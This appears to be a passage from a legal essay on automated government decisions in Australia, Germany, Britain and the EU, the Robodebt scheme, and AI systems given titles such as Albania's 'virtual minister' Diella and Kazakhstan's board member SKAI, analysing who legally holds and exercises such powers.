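Parliaments can avoid the problem by legislating. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, which dates from 2001 according to LSJ's *Computer says no*, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to do whatever the minister may or must do under migration law. A second subsection treats any decision such a program makes as the minister's. The decision therefore counts even if nobody has reached a conclusion about the applicant, which the test from Pintarich's case would otherwise require. In the Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), a written answer to a senator, the immigration department stressed that the programs run "under the Minister's control".

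If a program wasn't working correctly when it made a decision, the next section of the act lets the minister replace that decision, but only with one more favourable to the applicant.

The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system* reports that computers have been assessing parts of visa applications for more than twenty years, and that for some visas, including student visas, the automated steps include the decision to grant. A human officer makes every refusal, although section 495A allows computers to make those decisions too. The department probably automates grants but not refusals because people rarely go to court over a visa they have received.

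Dozens of other federal statutes have similar clauses, and they don't all put the same person in control. Section 101B of Australia's *National Health Act 1953* lets the minister arrange for computer programs to take administrative action that falls to the minister, but the programs run under the control of the secretary, the department's senior civil servant.

These clauses also cover matters on which the minister has discretion, which worried a parliamentary committee that reviewed plans for automated decisions in migration and biosecurity. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* quotes the committee's concern that a program might "operate as a fetter on discretionary power" by applying fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual attention. Common-law courts have long held that someone with discretion may adopt a policy but must remain willing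 to hear why a case is different. A program that rejected every staircase under 120 centimetres would fail that requirement, even if the limit were sensible.

A language model would do better on this point, because it can read the applicant's explanation and make an exception. But another objection is that the model would decide which explanations are good enough. The minister at least chose the 120 centimetres in the fixed rule, but would choose only a supplier and some instructions for the model.

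### Section 35a and decisions without choices

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act allows automatic equipment to issue an administrative act entirely by itself if a legal provision permits it and there is neither discretion nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum* (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). A *Beurteilungsspielraum*, or margin of appreciation, is room to judge whether a vague condition applies without full review by a court. The section took effect on 1 January 2017 (Ludwigs and Velling).

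The two conditions have kept such acts rare. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's survey of German law on automated decisions, *Germany* (2026), finds only a few practical examples, mainly vehicle registration and notices demanding the broadcasting fee. The rule for the fee, reproduced in Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets the regional broadcaster issue notices automatically, again only where the decision involves no discretion.

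Some older machines also fit the description. German lawyers classify a traffic light's signal as an administrative act addressed to everyone at the junction. A red light therefore places a legal duty on a driver even when no official knows she is there.

Some scholars argued that an automated act isn't an administrative act because nobody declares an intention. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the lawyer Jan Ziekow's reply that German law already recognizes administrative acts that don't express anybody's will. Like California law, it treats some applications as approved if the authority misses a deadline, even though no official has declared an intention.

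How section 35a would apply to Ana's staircases is less clear. The code's phrase "adequate for the expected number of guests" is vague, but a vague phrase doesn't necessarily give an official discretion. German courts can often review the meaning of such a phrase in full, in which case the official has no margin of appreciation and must grant the permit if the conditions are met. Read literally, section 35a would then allow a machine to decide, provided another provision permitted it. Some scholars want to exclude vague phrases such as "prevailing public interest" because they think algorithms can't handle them. But Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for that exclusion in the section's legislative history, and the argument is weaker now that language models handle vague phrases fairly well.

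Automation may also be permissible when a statute grants discretion in general but only one choice would be lawful in the particular case. Internal guidelines that commit an office to using its discretion in one way are a borderline case. If Ana wrote a guideline fixing 120 centimetres, a program might then be allowed to make a decision that would otherwise require a person.

An automated act that no legal provision permits is probably unlawful but remains effective until someone successfully challenges it. If it also involved discretion, it may be void. The authority must consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automatic procedure would miss. Taxpayers can request a human check in a special section of their return. Bavaria's 2022 law drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions and instead requires regular checks of the algorithms and a way for people to get advice and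 a hearing from a person.

### Robodebt

Clauses like section 495A depend on the official having a legal power for the program to use. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen without one. The Department of Human Services was looking for people who had been overpaid benefits. A person's entitlement depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the department had tax records of earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. Its software spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

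Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and lived on benefits for the other half. Her $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight over the year. If her income record covered the whole year, the software would treat her as having earned $500 in each fortnight on benefits, when she had earned nothing. She would then get a demand for repayment unless she could disprove the figure, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

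Under the social security legislation, people owed money only if the department had actually overpaid them, and their average income couldn't establish that. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that its information could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed the debt. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully demanded about 1.76 billion dollars from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million of this.

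A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, and that the proposal sent to the cabinet omitted this advice. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible at the time and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It estimated that the scheme cost the government about 565 million dollars more than it saved.

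Social security law already had a clause by which a program's decisions counted as those of the department's secretary. The clause did not make the demands lawful, because the secretary had no legal power to demand money based on an average, and crediting a decision to an office can't give the office a power it lacks. Yet most of the people who received demands paid at least something, so in Weber's terms the department had authority without the legal power.

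The software did what its designers intended. A clerk who believed in averaging could have made the same legal mistake by hand, but only a few times a day, and a colleague might have noticed. Holmes's findings were about ministers and senior civil servants, who had chosen the rule and kept using it after warnings. In this case, at least, the use of a machine didn't prevent an inquiry from finding the people responsible.

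### What has changed since

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in Australian government, with independent scrutiny of the algorithms and a clear way to seek review of decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on such a framework in late 2024. Until one is in force, the authority for each kind of automated decision comes from its own statute, as it does for visas. A narrower amendment to the Privacy Act, which applies from 10 December 2026, requires organizations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that could significantly affect people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay Robodebt's victims a further 475 million dollars.

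Britain has gone further in permitting automation. The Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions that fall to the minister, so long as an official is responsible for its operation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the general data protection rules. Since 5 February 2026, public bodies and companies have been able to make significant decisions about people with no meaningful human involvement, though stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked.

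In the European Union, by contrast, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has since 2018 prohibited significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as when a national law authorizes them and includes safeguards. This is one reason section 35a requires a specific legal provision.

The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 22 broadly. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. In 2023 the court held that the score is an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer quote a commentator's objection that people can check whether a human took part in a decision, but can hardly prove how much a score influenced that person. In February 2025, in a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to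 an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them. These rulings concern companies, but Article 22 also binds public authorities.

The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, and overseers will have to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

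Austria may have the clearest rule about whose will a decision requires. According to the explanatory notes to a government bill, published by the Austrian Parliament, existing law requires a human being to approve a written decision. The notes describe this approval as an act of official will concerning the individual case, which makes it incompatible with fully automated systems. The bill would add a section permitting such systems, and the chancellery's impact assessment, *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (Bundeskanzleramt, 2026), gives 2026 as the year it should take effect.

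In *Offener Brief AVG*, an open letter about the bill, the digital-rights group epicenter.works accepts full automation for low-risk mass procedures that follow clear rules, but objects that the bill takes too little account of how differently language models work. The group adds in an annex, *Beilage Offener Brief*, that a senior authority could choose the fields of use by regulation, with no statutory exclusion for sensitive matters. Germany may loosen its rule too. The industry association Bitkom welcomed a federal modernization agenda that promises a legal basis for fully automated acts. According to the federal government's June progress report (Bundesregierung, 2026), a bill to update the Administrative Procedure Act was due to go to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026.

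### Who uses the power

In each of these cases, the source, bearer and exerciser of the power are as follows.

| Decision | Source | Bearer | Exerciser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pintarich's letter | Taxation Administration Act | Office of Deputy Commissioner, by delegation | Nobody (majority); Celantano, through a program (Kerr) |
| Automated student visa | Migration Act | The minister | A program, under the minister's control |
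| German broadcasting-fee notice | Treaty between the German states | The regional broadcaster | A program |
| Robodebt demand | None | Nobody | Staff and software, without any legal power to use |
| British benefit decision | Social Security Act 1998 | The minister | An official or a computer |

The last column suggests that the law already lets something non-human exercise an office's power, and the wording of the statutes supports this. Section 495A refers to decisions made by the operation of a computer program and treats the minister as having made them, which would be unnecessary if the minister really had. Section 35a even describes an act that equipment issues entirely by itself.

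One can object that attribution proves the reverse. A gardener who sets a sprinkler on a timer waters the lawn even while asleep, and nobody credits the sprinkler. In the same way, the minister grants visas by arranging for a program to grant them, and the city's traffic department stops cars by installing a traffic light. The comparison fits the machines that German law permits, because they decide only cases that involve no discretion, where the people who wrote the rules have already settled every outcome.

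But it is hard to say which person corresponds to the gardener. The minister who arranged for a visa program may have left politics years ago, and the present minister may not know the program exists. Section 495A still credits today's visas to the present minister because she holds the office. She has real power to stop the program, but only because of her post. So the attribution is good evidence that the power belongs to the office, but weak evidence that a particular human used it.

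The wording of such a clause could matter on the weekend after Ana leaves and before Ben starts. Suppose a program grants simple garage permits automatically. If the ordinance credits its output to "the head of the permit office", a permit issued on Saturday is open to challenge because the office has no head that day. If the ordinance lets the permit office itself issue permits automatically, as the German rule does for the regional broadcaster, the permit is probably valid. The office would then be using its power without an officeholder, which it could never do when it issued permits on paper.

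Ziekow's reply about missed deadlines suggests a third possibility, that a program's output changes people's rights as a missed deadline does, without anyone exercising a power. This account fits a fee notice well, since the rules determine the fee and the notice only records it. It fits poorly when a language model assesses a staircase, because a missed deadline takes effect without any such assessment.

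The comparison with the sprinkler has the same limit. If the model decides that 105 centimetres is adequate for one bar and not for another, the person who switched it on didn't settle either outcome. Supporters of the human reading could then rely on the requirement that the minister control the program. If officials can't foresee, check or correct what a program does, a court might find that it isn't under the minister's control and that section 495A therefore doesn't apply. In that case, neither the minister nor anything else would legally have made those decisions.

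Requiring a human signature doesn't reliably return the power to human hands either. German law has few barriers to software that merely recommends a decision, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that civil servants may stop using their discretion and accept whatever it recommends. On paper, Ben would have refused the bar. But the SCHUFA ruling and the British test of meaningful involvement both consider how the decision was actually made, and on either approach his signature might not be enough to make the refusal his. Those rules exist to protect the person refused, though, and they give the software no standing of its own. The bar owner would still bring his case against the permit office.

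Each clause connects a program to an office or public body that people run, and that connection gives the program's output its legal force. The machine does not hold the power in any of these systems. If the council appointed the AI system head of the permit office and copied section 495A into its ordinance, the clause would credit the system's decisions to the system itself, as head of the office.

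## AI systems given titles and seats

No government is known to have gone as far as that council. Albania seemed to do so in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced an AI member of its board a month later, and the United Arab Emirates had already promised its cabinet an AI adviser. Titles reveal little about these posts, so one has to find out what legal document created each one, what the system can decide, who can overrule or remove it, and what it has done so far.

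### A minister by announcement

Diella began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services. The state's digital agency, AKSHI, developed it with Microsoft and launched it in January 2025. By September it had helped issue 36,600 digital documents, according to official figures in Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025). On 11 September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented his new cabinet and named Diella as its first member "not physically present". He promised that it would make all decisions on public tenders and that the tenders would be completely free of corruption. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption is one of the main obstacles.

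The next day President Bajram Begaj signed decree 331, which appointed Rama prime minister. Its second article is the legal basis for Diella's title. As translated in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, the article makes the prime minister responsible "for the establishment and functioning" of a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence called Diella. Other versions refer to a "virtual minister", which would be the head of a ministry rather than the ministry itself.

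A second decree, on 15 September, named sixteen ministers, and Diella wasn't among them. On the Albanian Government's cabinet list, Diella appears only in Rama's entry. CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that Begaj did not call Diella's role a ministerial post when journalists asked him whether the arrangement violated the constitution.

The decree therefore gives Rama a responsibility and gives Diella nothing, because making someone responsible for a thing doesn't give that thing any powers.

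In his speech to Parliament on 18 September, as published by the Albanian Government, Rama called Diella "the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", but towards the end he asked Parliament to let it speak during his own time, because it was in the president's decree only "as part of my responsibility". A figure in traditional Albanian dress then appeared on two large screens and spoke for three minutes. Opposition members banged on their tables until the session ended after 25 minutes (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

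### Whether a minister must be a person

In a scripted speech, the avatar of Diella, Albania's AI minister, said that the constitution is about duties and accountability and "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". This argument has some force for offices in general, since British law lets companies be directors, but it is much weaker as a reading of Albania's constitution. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Article 100 requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, someone able to deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. Article 103 also weakens the argument, because it opens ministerial posts to anyone who could be a member of parliament, and members must be citizens. The avatar acknowledged in the same speech that it had no citizenship.

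Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party took the two decrees to the Constitutional Court. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any law provided for. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

Most of those reasons concerned procedure. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges held that the disputed clauses address only the prime minister whom the president was appointing, so they aren't general rules that the court could review in the abstract. The opposition members also couldn't complain that the president had intruded on the powers of the government or Parliament, because they hadn't identified any power of their own that he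 had infringed.

The court then considered whether Diella met the conditions for being a minister and found that the decrees hadn't appointed Diella to anything. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of the "virtual minister" as an AI program that isn't a real person with legal capacity. The judges added that it isn't a ministry either, since it has no organizational structure, property or legal responsibility of its own. The court thus agreed with the opposition that Diella could not be a minister, which was partly why it rejected the opposition's challenge.

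Two of the judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the clauses down as unconstitutional. They had some reason to worry about the majority's argument. The majority held that the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to Diella because it is a program, not a person. By that reasoning, nobody could use those rules to challenge a decree that made a horse a minister. The argument works only together with the finding that the decrees appointed nobody, and a future president might sign a decree that plainly makes an appointment.

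The court also called the case unprecedented and stressed that using AI in government cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). According to 24 Ore's summary of the ruling, *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026), responsibility for anything an official does through an AI system stays with the official or body that holds the legal power. Institutions must have a clear legal basis for using such systems, supervise them, and be able to suspend them if someone may have tampered with the data.

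These remarks don't settle whether Parliament could give an AI system a lesser post. They concern the use of a tool, which can't by itself transfer a power. A statute can transfer one, and the Australian clauses on computer decisions show that legislators sometimes want to attribute a program's output to an office. An Albanian statute might be enough for a post like Ana's, to which the constitutional rules on ministers don't apply.

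Ben inherited Ana's unfinished cases along with her post. But if Rama resigned, his successor would apparently inherit no responsibility for Diella, because the court found that the decree concerns one particular prime minister. The next presidential decree would have to repeat the clause. The successor could probably still run the software, since the court regards setting it up as within a prime minister's powers, but the role of "virtual minister" would end when Rama left.

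### Tenders

*Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), an article by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, lists four stages of procurement at which the government planned to use Diella. The system would help draft the terms of reference, which describe what the government wants to buy. It would also specify who may bid, set price limits, and check that bidders' documents are complete. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at every stage before they took effect.

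That plan is more modest than Rama's promise that Diella would make all the decisions, but it would still give Diella considerable power. Whoever writes the specifications can sometimes decide the winner, as in the Russian auctions. If Diella drafted them and a busy expert approved nearly every draft, Diella would decide who won many contracts, even though a person signed each one.

There is little evidence that Diella, Albania's virtual minister, has made decisions on public tenders. In October 2025 DW found nothing to show that it had a real decision-making role, and the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW that it was "just a chatbot". Four months later, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu 2026) again described it as a chatbot and quoted Semanaj as unsure whether anyone had trained it as an independent system. The Constitutional Court called the platform an instrument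 for processing tender data, but that describes its purpose rather than what it has done. Public reports don't identify any contract that Diella awarded or any bidder that it rejected. Its best-documented work is still the 36,600 documents it helped to issue before it had a title.

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior people at AKSHI, the agency that manages Diella. Shehu reports that prosecutors suspect irregularities in tenders for digital infrastructure and services. Nobody has shown that this affected Diella, and the allegations may prove unfounded. But Rama had promoted the system by arguing that software doesn't take bribes, and the people who choose its instructions, data and price limits can still be bribed.

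Rama liked to describe Diella as family. At a conference in Berlin in October 2025, he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament, which would record sessions and suggest replies in debates. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) quotes him saying, half in jest, that "she is very loyal to her father". In Weber's terms, this kind of loyalty belongs to a traditional chief's retainer rather than an officeholder.

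### The face on the screen

Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor. In December 2024 she signed a contract that, by her account, allowed the state to use them for one year for the assistant on e-Albania. Nobody told her that Diella would join the cabinet. She found out at home with her family, while watching the presentation of the new government. Strangers have since addressed her in the street as "Minister Diella".

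In February 2026 she sued the Council of Ministers, Rama, AKSHI and the company that helped produce the avatar in the Administrative Court in Tirana. She asked the court to suspend Diella until it had decided the case and to award her a million euros in damages. The government replied that the claim had no basis and that it welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. The judges refused the suspension later that month but allowed the main case to continue, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

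Bisha didn't sue Diella, because an AI system can't be sued. Her case depends on whether the government used her image in ways her contract didn't cover, and the Constitutional Court's ruling may affect that. If Diella never became a minister, the government could argue that it was still only the assistant Bisha had agreed to. She could answer that data protection law covers how people use someone's face, whatever the judges call the role, and that Rama showed hers to Parliament to promote his government.

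### A vote on a Kazakh board

Rama's announcement credited Diella with decision-making power that no decree gave it. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, made a more specific claim in October 2025, when it announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors as an independent voting member. The fund holds the state's shares in the national oil company, the railways and the world's largest uranium producer. It said it had trained SKAI on its internal documents, including past board decisions.

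SKAI's vote is probably not legally binding. Under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person can be a director. Unless legislators have made an exception for the fund, SKAI's vote can't count towards a majority, and a decision that passed only because of it would be open to challenge. Responsibility for a bad decision would also fall on the human directors, who owe duties to the fund and can be liable for its losses. The government, as sole shareholder, chooses the board and could end SKAI's membership at any time.

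Testing whether the seat has any power would require minutes of a meeting where the humans split evenly and SKAI broke the tie. No such meeting is publicly known. If one occurred and the result stood, the power might still belong to whoever writes SKAI's instructions, just as the power of the planning board's second seat moved to the chair who controlled it.

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that a program called VITAL would vote on its investments. One of its partners later explained that the law didn't recognize the program as a director, so it had observer status. But the human directors had agreed not to invest in any company without VITAL's approval.

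That agreement gave VITAL something close to a veto, and in Weber's sense it may have had more authority than Diella, since people did what its output indicated. But it had no legal authority, and the directors could easily have dropped the agreement if VITAL had rejected a company they all favored.

### Advisers and a candidate

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies.

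As announced, the system can only advise, and ministers may ignore it. But advisers can be powerful, as Weber observed of experts serving a ruler who lacks their training, and no human adviser sits on every board in the country. If the system's advice on, say, desalination plants were too optimistic, every board might make the same mistake in the same year. Outsiders can't easily check whether its advice influences decisions, because the cabinet deliberates in private.

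In 2024 Victor Miller, a resident of Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor on behalf of VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's tools. He promised to let it make all the decisions while he handled the physical parts of the job. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that candidates must be qualified voters and a bot is not one. The local authorities put Miller on the ballot under his own name. OpenAI shut the bot down for breaking its rules against political campaigning, and Miller then set it up again. He won about 3 percent of the vote in the August primary.

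If Miller had won, he, not VIC, would have been the mayor. His promise would have given VIC authority in Herbert Simon's sense, because he meant to follow its decisions without examining their merits, but no court would have enforced the promise. The San Francisco company that switched VIC off, at least briefly, during the campaign could also have removed it from city hall.

Private organizations have given AI systems grander titles. *Is 2026 the year machines start to take the top roles*, from the British research foundation Nesta, describes a Chinese gaming company, NetDragon Websoft, that named a program called Tang Yu as its chief executive, and an English boarding school that appointed an AI "principal headteacher" to advise its human headmaster. In its most ambitious example, an AI company has bought an island in the Philippines and plans to place it under a council of seventeen AI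 agents modelled on historical figures, including Nelson Mandela as justice minister and Florence Nightingale as health minister. The island is private property inside an existing state, so the council would have at most the powers of a landlord.

### Titles compared with powers

| System | What people announced | What is documented | Who can end its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella (Albania) | Minister who decides all public tenders | Website assistant; a decree makes the prime minister responsible for it | The prime minister |
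| SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna) | Independent director with a vote | No decision known to have turned on its vote | The government, as shareholder |
| National AI System (UAE) | Advisory member of the cabinet and of federal boards | No published record of its advice | The cabinet |
| VIC (Cheyenne) | Mayor in all but body | A human candidate with about 3 percent of the vote | Miller or OpenAI |
| VITAL (Hong Kong) | Voting board member | Observer whose approval the directors chose to require | The directors |

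Humans can take back any power these systems hold at will. No later appointment is known to have given an AI system more power than the vote that Samruk-Kazyna announced.

Being easy to dismiss doesn't by itself disqualify a system from office, since a prime minister can quickly dismiss most human ministers too. But until he is dismissed, a human minister can sign a valid order that the prime minister dislikes. Diella has no orders to sign, so Rama would only have to stop mentioning it to remove it.

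Judges with secure tenure are hard to remove. A legislature could try to give an AI system similar protection by forbidding the government to replace or retrain it except for stated faults. No legislature is known to have done so. The rule would also have to bind the supplier, who could otherwise change the system without formally removing it.

Tornado Cash is the best example of a machine that nobody can recall, though it is not an AI system and has no title. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to make it hard to trace. In 2020 its developers gave up their ability to alter or stop its main programs. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. In November 2024 a US appeals court held that the Treasury had no power to sanction those programs as property, since nobody can own something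 that nobody can control. The programs kept running throughout. But they follow fixed rules and have no discretion, and no one is obliged to obey them.
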